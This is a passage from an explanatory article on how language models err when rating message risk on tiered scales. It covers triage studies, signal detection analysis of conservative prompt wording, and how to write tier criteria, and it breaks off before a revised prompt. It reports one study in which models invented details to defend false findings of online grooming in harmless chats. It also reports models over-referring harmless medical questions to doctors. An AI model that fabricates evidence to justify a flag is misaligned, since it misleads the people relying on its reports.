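| ChatGPT-5.5 | 7 (4.7%) | 8 (5.3%) | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 (9.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 (13.3%) | 11 (7.3%) | 11 | 9 | 11 |

Across the full set, Gemini and Grok under-rated more often than they over-rated, while ChatGPT's errors were nearly even. Outside the emergencies, all three over-rated slightly more often than they under-rated. The same models could therefore over-rate more often than they under-rate in a service that sees few emergencies, although the differences are small and 100 questions are too few to be sure. Under-rating would still be a serious problem if the service existed to catch emergencies, since Grok under-rated 22% of those in the set.

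### The pull toward the middle

Models can also err toward the middle of a scale, rating low-risk items too high and high-risk items too low. ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, became known for missing emergencies after a study in Nature Medicine. The study, Ramaswamy's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each version had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassuring comment. The chatbot had to choose between home care, a doctor's visit within weeks, a visit within 24–48 hours and the emergency department.

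Half of the cases had a single right answer. In those, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%) and too much care in 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could manage at home (65%). For the two levels of care in between, the counts imply that it was right about 84% of the time.

Errors on cases at either end of the scale can only move them inward, so the direction of these errors isn't evidence about the model. Errors were much more common at the ends, which suggests a pull toward the middle, but the choice of cases could also explain this. The 64 emergency responses came from only four case descriptions covering two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. When Ramaswamy added textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all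 128 responses. It seems to have had more trouble with emergencies that were still developing than with the top tier in general.

Answer format also affects how many emergencies a model appears to miss. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original case descriptions, without the extra variants, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. With the original prompt, the models under-rated the four emergencies in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the same facts came in a patient's own voice and the models could answer freely, but was 21% when they had to answer the same message with a single letter.

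All the under-rated free answers advised same-day care, which falls between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the two language models that sorted the answers into tiers chose the lower one. But free answers were more accurate in another experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, on an asthma case they had written themselves. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers, but in only 4, 6 and 0 of 25, respectively, when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Results from free conversation are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform when it must output a single label, and could overstate or understate the urgency it will assign.

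### Severe cases with low labels

Models sometimes give low risk labels to content about suicide that belongs at the top of the scale. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave low labels to more than half of the top-tier posts even though it was instructed to be conservative, while OpenAI's moderation service gave high labels to lower-risk posts.

The ensemble that Holley and colleagues tested used the bottom tier too rarely but the top tier about as often as the clinicians did. That looks more like over-rating harmless entries than avoiding both ends of the scale.

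Ramaswamy also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line. The test used 14 case descriptions: seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again each with and without laboratory results and similar findings. For ten of the descriptions, the banner appeared in none of the 160 responses. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses about a patient who had not thought of a method. In six descriptions the patient had considered a method, and only one of those ever triggered the banner. The banner didn't follow severity in either direction, so moving a threshold would not have fixed the problem. It is a separate product feature and may not reflect how the underlying model would label the same message.

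### Possible explanations

Researchers have suggested several causes, which predict different patterns of error.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training makes models cautious | Over-rating across the scale, with few misses | Compare the same model before and after safety training |
| Training text contains too many severe cases | Over-rating in subjects where public writing concentrates on severe cases | Train copies of a model on different mixes of cases |
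| The item lacks context | Fewer errors once the missing facts are there | Grade the same items with and without those facts |
| Models avoid the end points | Errors inward from both ends | Add an extra tier beyond each end |

Chintalapati and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the stronger models to answer "no information". GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely gave that answer, but it differs from the newer models in many other ways, and none of these studies compared one model before and after safety training. Safety training is also a poor explanation for missed emergencies, unless it makes models reluctant both to say alarming things and to dismiss a risk. A before-and-after comparison would need both severe and harmless items to test this.

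Training text could explain errors in opposite directions. Al Haddad and colleagues propose that models over-rate software flaws because their training data emphasize the serious ones. A reviewer of Ramaswamy's study proposed that medical texts contain too few cases at either extreme, which would shift answers toward the middle. Both could be true, since the two subjects have different literatures, but an explanation that fits either result needs a direct test, which neither study ran. Retraining a large model on different mixes of text would be expensive, but researchers could try fine-tuning a small model (training it further on a limited set of examples).

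Missing context is the only one of the four explanations that these studies tested by changing the input, and the results are mixed. When Ramaswamy added objective findings, over-rating of cases suited to home care fell from 95% to 34%, but under-rating of emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. If missing information were the only problem, both error rates should have fallen. Another possibility is that normal test results lower the rating of any case, including one that is dangerous for other reasons. Adding abnormal results to some of the harmless cases and normal but irrelevant results to others would help distinguish between these explanations.

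More text did help in the work on clinical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 with one paragraph of the trial report to 0.71 with the whole report. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't take in a whole report, got slightly worse as it received more paragraphs. Models can also fail to use the context they have. In the software test, Claude 3 Haiku's answers led to "Act" for 62% of flaws at both the leisure center and the national power company, although none of the leisure center's reference labels was "Act".

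Grading the same items on a longer scale would test whether a model avoids end points. Suppose the forum added a tier above "high" for disasters affecting many people, and no message in the sample fit that tier. If the model had been avoiding "high" because it was the last tier, some emergencies it used to rate moderate should move up to high. None of these studies tried this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed how models answered but kept the same four levels.

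A model may also choose the middle because it is uncertain. Suppose it gives a message a 40% chance of belonging in tier 1 and a 20% chance for each of tiers 2, 3 and 4. Tier 1 is the most likely, but the average is 2.2, so tier 2 is the best choice if large errors are much worse than small ones. A pull toward the middle could be a reasonable response to uncertainty. It would shrink on items that are easy for the model, which fits ChatGPT Health's perfect score on textbook emergencies.

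The order of the options could matter too. Al Haddad and colleagues always listed them in the same order and acknowledge that models sometimes favor the first or last item in a list. Reversing the list would be an easy way to test for this, and they recommend shuffling the options in future work.

### Finding a model's lean on a small sample

The forum's staff could find out in a few days which way their own model errs. They should start with a plain prompt that defines the tiers and asks for a label, without advising the model on what to do when in doubt or asking it to be careful. They should use the same model, answer format and information about each message as the working service, since all three can change the result.

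They then need messages from every tier. Only 2% of the forum's messages belong in the high tier, so finding 50 emergencies by random sampling would take about 2,500 messages. Staff can add emergencies from past cases, preferably ones that were found without the model's help. If they looked only among messages the model had rated high, they would find its false alarms but none of its misses. Slightly reworded copies of one message shouldn't count as separate cases. A reviewer raised this objection to Ramaswamy's 960 responses, because most of the variations barely affected the answers.

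At least two people should label the messages without seeing the model's answers and settle their disagreements before comparing their labels with the model's. The model should grade every message more than once. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their questions about ten days later, the advice changed in a way that mattered for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 15% with Grok 4.1.

Staff should count the errors separately for each reference tier before calculating any average. The middle tiers are the most informative about lean, because a model can err in both directions there. To keep the comparison fair, staff can count only errors of one tier:

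| Reference label | One tier too high | One tier too low |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 12 |
| Moderate | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 66 | 17 |

In these figures from the invented matrix, the model clearly tends to rate messages too high. It also under-rated 5 of the 20 high messages. A single average would hide that it both over-rates ordinary messages and misses some emergencies.

A small sample of errors can suggest a lean that the model doesn't have. If a model were equally likely to overrate and underrate risk, 10 errors would still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. With 20 errors, a split of 15 to 5 or worse would happen only about 4% of the time, so that many are enough to detect a strong lean. Collecting 20 errors takes about 80 middle-tier messages if the model mislabels a quarter of them by one tier. Missed emergencies need a separate count. Even if the model catches all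 of 30 emergencies, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

To predict the workload, staff should multiply each tier's error rates by the number of messages they receive in that tier. Without this step, a sample with equal numbers from each tier would make emergencies look far too common. Staff should also note which errors cross the threshold for action, since a bias between "none" and "low" may need no correction.

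If the lean does matter, the staff can look for its cause by rerunning the same messages with one change at a time, such as adding the earlier part of a conversation or reversing the order of the tiers. They should set aside some labeled messages to check the final version, and repeat the test when the provider updates the model.

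## What a conservative instruction does to the labels

Suppose the forum's staff find that their model misses emergencies. The obvious remedy is to add "When in doubt, choose the higher tier" to its instruction. Recall will probably rise, because some serious messages that used to fall just below the action line will now be above it. Harmless messages that looked equally doubtful will also move up.

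### Cut-points on a severity score

The trade-off is easiest to see if we imagine that the model gives each message a severity score and sorts it using three cut-points, the scores at which a message moves into the next tier. A language model doesn't necessarily compute such a score, but imagining one separates two things that a builder might want to change. One is where the cut-points are, and the other is discrimination, which is how far apart the scores of serious and harmless messages are.

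In a hypothetical example with only the action line, harmless messages score 0 on average and serious ones score 2. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some harmless messages sound alarming and some serious ones are understated. With the line at 1.5, the model flags 6.7% of harmless messages and 69% of serious ones. Lowering it to 0.5 raises those rates to 31% and 93%.

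A rule about doubt could cause this shift. Suppose the model is unsure about every message that scores between 0.5 and 2.5 and, without a rule, flags only those above 1.5, the middle of that range. If the instruction says to choose the higher tier when in doubt, the model flags all of them, and the cut-point drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The rule has a larger effect when the range of doubt is wider.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 messages, of which 100 are serious. Its last row shows a model with better discrimination.

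| Gap between average scores | Cut-point | Harmless messages flagged | Serious messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60 of 900 | 69 of 100 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 278 of 900 | 93 of 100 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 60 of 900 | 93 of 100 | 61% |

Lowering the cut-point finds 24 more people in danger and adds 218 false alarms, about nine for each additional person found. The model with the wider gap finds the same 93 people without extra false alarms. Moving the cut-point doesn't widen the gap, so it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. More information about each message, clearer criteria or a better model might widen it.

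Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgment, puts a number on each part. Let H be recall and F the share of harmless messages that the model flags, and let z convert a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, and c, the criterion, measures how far the cut-point lies above the midpoint between the two averages. In the example, d′ is 2 at both cut-points, while c falls from +0.5 to −0.5. A lower c means the model flags more readily. Papers that use this theory often call d′ "sensitivity", the word medical papers use for recall.

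Real scores may not form two equally wide curves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. In models trained to follow instructions, the ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.63, where equal spreads would give 1. Serious messages on a forum could plausibly be spread out in a similar way, because some people describe a plan and others barely hint at one. If the ratio were 0.6, lowering the cut-point to 0.5 would raise recall to only 82% instead of 93%, with the same false-alarm rate of 31%. A conservative instruction would then help least with the understated messages, which staff worry about most.

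### How far wording moves the criterion

The best direct evidence comes from a related problem, whether a model refuses a request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests and changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's text. They tested eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing anything that might enable harm, or asking for clarification. They wrote a vague version of each priority, an explicit version, and a version with a default for unclear cases, such as "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default".

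All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The prompt's priority explained 29% of the variation in the criterion (how readily a model refuses) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of such variation in discrimination (how well it tells safe requests from unsafe ones). More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse, but didn't reliably improve discrimination.

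The average shift was modest. The criterion fell from 0.55 under the answering prompts to 0.30 under the refusal prompts, a quarter of a standard deviation. If d′ was 2.4 in both conditions, which is close to the values Gupta and Tanwisuth report, switching from answering to refusal prompts would raise a typical model's refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. The invented example above moves the cut-point four times as far.

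Discrimination (d′) depended mostly on the model. Across a set ranging from small open models to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, differences between models accounted for 91% of the variation in d′ that other factors left unexplained. A builder whose classifier produces too many false alarms and too many misses therefore has more to gain from trying another model than from rewording the request for caution.

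These results are an analogy, since refusal is a choice between two actions and rating a message involves four tiers. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Clarifying questions counted as non-refusals, which may be why prompts that stressed clarification seemed to reduce discrimination slightly.

Researchers have also moved the criterion without changing any words. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested 44 open models on whether a situation called for action. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran moved the criterion, and training the model to imitate its adjusted copy made the change permanent. Neither step significantly changed discrimination, which supports the idea that criterion and discrimination are separate, although the study tested decisions to act, not risk tiers.

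A prompt can also fail to move a badly placed cut-point. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Across five versions of the prompt, no model recognized more than 16% of the AI messages. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one 69–90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so a different cut-point on its confidence ratings would have caught many more AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini ranked the pair correctly only 20–34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. No instruction about what to do when in doubt could fix that, because the model tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI.

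### Wording that lowers a cut-point

An explicit rule such as "When in doubt, choose the higher tier" is easy to spot, but a builder who deletes only that rule may leave in other phrases that can have the same effect without mentioning doubt. The effects in the table follow from the wording of the phrases, but their size will differ between models and needs testing.

| Wording | Likely effect | Example from the forum |
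|---|---|---|
| "When in doubt, choose the higher tier" | Lowers every cut-point to the bottom of the doubtful range | The message about the landlord moves from low to moderate |
| "Any sign of" danger | Lets one weak sign outweigh everything else in the message | "This commute is killing me" counts as a sign |
| "Potential" or "possible" harm | Asks whether harm is imaginable instead of how serious it is | A question about a new prescription could involve an overdose |
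| "Missing a case could cost a life" | Makes false alarms look cheap, without naming a boundary | Any tier may rise, by an unknown amount |
| Low tier described only as "everything else" | Gives the model nothing to match a mild message against except the higher tiers | Ordinary sadness partly fits "some danger" and fits nothing else |

Very few messages fall into the leftover tier when the higher tiers are described broadly, but doubtful messages go there by default when the higher tiers have strict descriptions, such as a stated plan and a date.

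Telling a model how common dangerous items are also moves its cut-point, sometimes perhaps too far. Laubrock told models what share of the texts was written by AI, then compared how much their answers shifted with how much the new share justified. Most chat-trained models shifted too far, while the same models before that training shifted too little. If the forum's model is told that "one message in ten is serious", it may therefore flag more or fewer than one in ten.

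Real prompts often combine several of these phrases. *AI Triage Prompt* reproduces the instruction that researchers gave ChatGPT-4o to sort emergency patients at a Turkish hospital into red, yellow and green. Its second rule, "Prioritize patient safety", tells the model to weight abnormal vital signs and high-risk complaints heavily in borderline cases. Although the rule never mentions a higher category, it gives extra weight only to evidence of higher risk, so the model will tend to move a borderline patient with one abnormal reading and four normal ones into a more urgent category.

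The green category in the same prompt requires stable vital signs, but the hospital did not record heart rate systematically, and missing values stayed blank. A model that takes the definition literally can't confirm that a patient with a blank heart rate has stable vital signs, which is another reason to avoid green. A builder could remove that reason by stating what a blank means.

### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

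A "conservative" classifier can be one that flags readily or one that is slow to flag, so a colleague who asks for one may want either. Published work also uses the word both ways. Chintalapati and colleagues call labels "overconservative" when too many clinical trials come out as high risk. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* calls models conservative when they are reluctant to say that action is needed. Gupta and Tanwisuth use signal detection terms, in which a readiness to say "yes" is liberal. A model that refuses at the slightest suspicion therefore has a "liberal" criterion, though a safety team would probably call it conservative.

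The prompt's text settles the question better than its name. Compare two instructions for the forum:

- Choose high unless the message rules out immediate danger.
- Choose high only if the message clearly describes immediate danger.

A message such as "I don't think I'll be around much longer" shows neither safety nor danger, so it goes into the high tier under the "unless" instruction and stays out under the "only if" instruction. The model will flag readily if a message must show safety to get into a lower tier, and will be slow to flag if a message must show danger to get into a higher one. Staff should check which of these the prompt requires at each boundary, because one prompt can require proof of danger for the high tier and proof of safety for the none tier.

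### Experiments that changed the prompt

Naming a danger in the prompt can be enough to make models report it. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, provided early evidence by testing six models from 2023 and 2024 on eight excerpts from real chats, none of which involved grooming (gaining someone's trust to exploit them). One prompt asked whether a participant was "at risk", and another asked whether the same person was "at risk of online grooming". Each model answered ten times. The researchers scored the answers from +2 (no grooming found, with good evidence) to −2 (a definite false finding with harmful reasoning), with 0 for an inconclusive answer.

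Two of the excerpts were sexual conversations between teenagers, which some models refused to discuss. The table averages the scores for the other six, across both participants.

| Model | "At risk?" | "At risk of online grooming?" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 0.0 |

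All six models did worse when the question mentioned grooming. Grooming is only one kind of risk, so the narrower question should have produced fewer positive answers. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a model asked only about "risk" could score well without considering grooming. Because every conversation was free of grooming, the experiment could not measure how many real cases the models would miss, and the narrower question might have reduced that number.

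The models' reasons suggest that the cut-point was not the only thing that changed. Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she wanted male approval. Prosser and Edwards also found that models invented details more often when defending a false finding, and also when the prompt mentioned grooming. Invented evidence raises the severity scores of harmless conversations. If it raises them more than the scores of dangerous ones, the gap between the two narrows and discrimination gets worse.

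A more recent study tested whether models do better when asked to be careful or when given facts. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) asked eight models whether a person could safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine, a question that sometimes has no clear answer. Adding a checklist to the prompt made all eight models recognize more of the ambiguous cases, but overall accuracy fell for four. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 95% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 31% of all questions correctly, slightly fewer than a program that always answered "yes". Adding drug facts instead raised accuracy for all eight, although six recognized fewer ambiguous cases. With both the checklist and the facts, accuracy rose for seven.

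This is another analogy, because "ambiguous" is not a higher risk tier. Still, the checklist had much the same effect as a conservative instruction, while the facts seem to have helped the models tell the cases apart.

In a study of medical triage, a better prompt reduced over-triage but appeared to increase it. OwnYourAI's *Diagnosis and Triage Performance of Contemporary Large Language Models*, a summary by an AI consultancy, describes how eight older models sorted 48 short cases into four levels of urgency, with and without a structured prompt that included example cases. With the structured prompt, accuracy rose from 77% to 86%. The reported over-triage rate also rose, from 53% to 66%, which the summary presents as a trade-off of a "safety-first" approach.

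Those over-triage figures are shares of the errors, however. The summary also gives the share of advice that was at least as urgent as it should have been, which makes it possible to work out the counts for all 384 answers:

| | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 295 | 331 |
| Too urgent | 47 | 32 |
| Not urgent enough | 42 | 21 |

Advice that was not urgent enough fell by half and over-triage fell by a third, so over-triage made up a larger share of the remaining errors. (It was 60% of errors by the counts; the 66% is probably an average of the models' separate percentages.) Moving the cut-points alone would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other, so the models must have become better at distinguishing levels of urgency. The prompt's examples probably helped by showing the models where the boundaries lay. The study added the structure and the examples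 together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Over-rating can also fall when the prompt doesn't mention caution. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten ChatGPT models 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted on a medical advice site. Two physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each. The default prompt was an instruction to choose one of three levels. The "recognition-primed" prompt added instructions to recall typical cases, imagine carrying out the usual decision and check whether it would work. The "data-frame" prompt had instructions to form an interpretation, look for facts that didn't fit and consider alternatives. Each model answered every case ten times with each prompt.

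| Right level of care | Default prompt | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2 cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Doctor's visit (30 cases) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

With the default prompt, the models told people to see a doctor or go to a hospital in almost seven out of eight answers about problems they could have managed at home. The longer prompts roughly doubled the share of correct self-care advice, but 88% of all errors across the three prompts were recommendations for more urgent care than the problem needed.

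Accuracy on doctor's visits could stay steady even if the cut-points shifted. If both rose, some of these cases would drop wrongly to self-care while others would come down correctly from "emergency", and the two changes could offset each other. There is some sign of this in individual models. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1 went from recognizing no self-care cases to recognizing 44% of them, while its accuracy on doctor's visits fell from 90% to 83%. GPT-4.1 mini recognized no self-care cases with either the default or the data-frame prompt, but its accuracy on doctor's visits rose from 68% with the first to 87% with the second. With the default prompt, it had probably been sending many of those patients to the emergency room, so the upper cut-point seems to have moved while the lower one did not.

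Changing the prompt had little effect on GPT-5.2, whose two versions recognized at most 3% of self-care cases with any prompt. By contrast, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 went from 17% to 36% with the recognition-primed prompt. Kopka and Feufel suggest that GPT-5.2 has a built-in tendency to recommend professional care that prompting doesn't change. A prompt tuned on one version of a model may therefore stop working on the next.

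The longer prompts named a theory of decision-making, listed steps to follow and asked for a written analysis before the answer, and any of these might have caused the improvement. Kopka and Feufel point out that extra reasoning alone is an unlikely explanation, because models that already reason before answering improved too. The set also included only two emergencies, too few to show whether the longer prompts would cause dangerous misses.

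To isolate the effect of a conservative instruction, the forum's staff would have to change only that sentence and count false alarms and misses with and without it. If false alarms rise and misses fall, the instruction has probably lowered the threshold for flagging. If false alarms rise and misses stay the same, it has only added work.

### What the labels can look like

Suppose the forum adopts the rule about doubt and the model then labels a new batch of 1,000 messages. As before, staff must read everything the model rates moderate or high. The figures in this table are invented.

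| Reference label | Model: none | Model: low | Model: moderate | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 190 | 70 | 20 | 700 |
| Low | 10 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 200 |
| Moderate | 0 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 430 | 275 | 182 | 113 | 1,000 |

The model flags 295 messages, including 95 of the 100 that staff needed to see, so recall is 95% and precision is 32%. The five it misses are moderate messages that it labels low, so every emergency reaches the queue.

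This batch contains more serious messages than the one in the earlier matrix, so only the rates are comparable. Before the rule, the forum's model flagged 90% of serious messages and 11.7% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion close to zero. With the rule, it flags 95% and 22.2%, for a d′ of about 2.4 and a criterion of −0.44. Discrimination has hardly changed, but the cut-point has dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations.

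At the old rates, the model would have found 90 people in this batch and raised 106 false alarms. With the rule, it finds five more people and raises 94 more false alarms, about 19 for each additional person found. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wasted review, the rule is barely worth using, as long as staff have time to read everything.

The high tier is harder to defend. Staff stop other work for each of the 113 messages in it, and only 28 are emergencies. Another 35 belong in the day's queue, and 50 need no response. The forum could keep the rule at the boundary between low and moderate, which determines whether anyone reads a message, and drop it at the boundary between moderate and high. Staff would still receive 295 flags, and fewer would interrupt other work. But some emergencies might then wait in the day's queue, so staff would need to check how many of the 28 stayed in the high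 tier.

Most of the wrong flags are on messages that belong in the low tier. The model flagged 110 of those 200 messages, but only 90 of the 700 that belong in the none tier. A distressed person who is in no danger is therefore about four times as likely to trigger a false alarm as someone who shows no sign of danger or distress.

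## Writing criteria for the lower tiers

The rule about doubt only partly explains the false alarms on messages that belonged in the low tier. The forum defines both the "none" and "low" tiers by the lack of any sign of danger, so a message with one ambiguous phrase fits neither. The next tier up requires only "some danger", which an ambiguous phrase can easily satisfy.

### Tiers defined by what is missing

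Many real scales also give little or no description of their lower tiers. A sample moderation prompt in Anthropic's developer documentation lists four levels from "No risk" to "High risk" and describes none of them. The model has to choose a level according to its confidence that the message needs moderating. The choice matters because Anthropic suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and sending users with many medium-risk ones to human review. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines safe content as content "generally considered safe". Qwen3Guard is a classifier trained on labeled examples, so the circular definition may do little harm. A general-purpose model given only the prompt must guess from the tier's name what belongs in it.

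A leftover category can lose most of its items this way. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) tested a published codebook (a written guide to labeling) that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve kinds of event. Its "Other" category was for incidents that were "not easily categorized" or fitted nowhere else. Of the reports that belonged there, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, labeled only 42% correctly and labeled 30% as assassinations. That mistake was easy to make because the codebook's notes on assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds or marks of torture.

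The name of the category was doing some of the work of a definition. When Tai and Li replaced all the category names with codes, the model's F1 for "Other" fell from 0.40 to 0.24. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1, and is high only if both are high.)

A model can also put too many items in a leftover category. In a second codebook, for politicians' statements about European summits, "Descriptive" meant that a statement gave nobody credit or blame. Llama labeled 70 statements "Descriptive", but 29 of them belonged in other categories. One note in the codebook treated statements with "must" or "should" as descriptive, while another allowed them to count as giving credit. Contradictory conditions like these can lead a model to put serious messages in a vague low tier.

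Writing out the full conditions for every tier can reduce both kinds of error. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 notes from 566 invented calls to a nurse line and had it choose an outcome for each, ranging from an ambulance to care at home. The basic prompt explained how urgent each outcome was, but not which symptoms belonged to it. Another version added the guideline that nurses use for the caller's complaint, which lists questions under each outcome, including home care.

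| What the model had | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and their urgency | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| The same, with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| The full guideline for the complaint | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| One guideline question at a time, with a fixed rule to pick the outcome | 95% | 2% | 4% |

These figures overstate how well the guidelines work, because the guidelines' publisher wrote the test notes and designed each one around a single guideline question. On two sets of cases from other sources, the question-by-question system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinicians thought those cases had too little detail to settle without asking the caller for more, and written criteria can't supply facts that are missing from the item.

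### Rewriting the tiers

The rewrite should start with the lowest tier and define it by conditions that a message can meet. With a criterion such as "the writer is upset about an everyday problem", the model can look for something in the message instead of having to rule something out, as it must with "no sign of danger". Tai and Li made this change to their "Other" category. Their new entry covers reports that don't give enough information about the attacker and the target, and events outside every other category, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance. On new documents, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.49, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

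The next step is to write explicit exclusions for items that look serious but aren't. The nurse-line guidelines include a question about blood in vomit, with an exception for "few red streaks in vomit that only happened once". Without the exception, a model that applied the question perfectly would still rate those callers too high. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) similarly simulates human annotators who make no mistakes. If their codebook omits the rule that violent events aren't protests, they count violent events as protests.

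Models don't always follow exclusions, though. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes an audit of passages that a model had labeled as matching a definition. The model repeatedly labeled passages that violated the definition, often because it failed to apply an explicit exclusion. One exclusion quoted in the paper has "do not apply" followed by "unless", which is hard for people to follow too. A shorter exclusion that also names the right tier ("grief after a death is low") is probably easier to follow.

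Near-miss examples show where a tier's boundary lies. A near miss almost meets the tier's conditions but lacks one thing, so it is most useful beside an example that has it. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) gives such a pair in a rubric for overconfident medical claims. The rubric counts "Migraines last 4–72 hours" as overconfident, but not the same sentence with "typically" added.

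Disputed cases are probably the best source of near misses. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. Experts then labeled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they used the codebook that experts had spent six months refining by hand. The method needs only a few hours of expert time. The experts' explanations matter as well as their labels, because explanations can be turned into rules.

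The top tier needs a minimum of evidence. Tai and Li's other edit changed the notes on assassination so that a body with signs of violence counted only if the report showed that someone had singled out the victim. With both edits in place, F1 for "Other" reached 0.54 on new documents, and this time the gain was too large to be explained by chance. Precision for assassination rose from 74% to 80%, while recall stayed about the same (75% and 76%). A stricter condition would normally lose some true cases, so the extra cases the old wording let in must have been mostly wrong.

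The prompt can require the model to quote the words that justify a high risk rating, and a program can then check that those words appear in the message. This check would catch some of the invented evidence that Prosser and Edwards found in models' defenses of false alarms about grooming, but it wouldn't catch a real quotation that the model has misread.

Finally, each boundary needs its own tie-break rule, because even people find neighboring tiers hard to tell apart. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two items was riskier. When the items were one level apart on a five-level scale, annotators picked the intended one 61.8% of the time, called a tie 22.4% of the time and otherwise picked the other item. When the gap was wider, they picked the intended one 80.2% of the time. The levels came mostly from the combined verdicts of other classifiers, so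 some answers that disagreed with them may have been sensible.

In Microsoft's *content filter severity levels*, content that "promotes harmful acts" sits one level below content that "endorses serious harm", so the word "serious" has to separate them. A useful tie-break would be based on a fact to look for, such as a specific victim or a date. A "when in doubt" rule depends instead on the model's own uncertainty, and nobody can say in advance how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

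If experts can't agree on a tie-break, the scale may have too many tiers. According to *SuiChat-CN* (2026), an earlier project labeled suicide risk on eleven levels, but the labels were so inconsistent that it used only two levels for its evaluation. *SuiChat-CN* uses six levels, including one for irrelevant content, with a written boundary for each.

### One prompt before and after

The forum's old prompt was short:

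> Rate the risk in this message as none, low, moderate or high.
>
> None: no sign of danger to anyone.
>
> Low: distress, but no sign of danger.
>
> Moderate: some danger, not immediate.
>
> High: immediate danger.
>
> When in doubt, choose the higher tier.

A version with all five changes might read:

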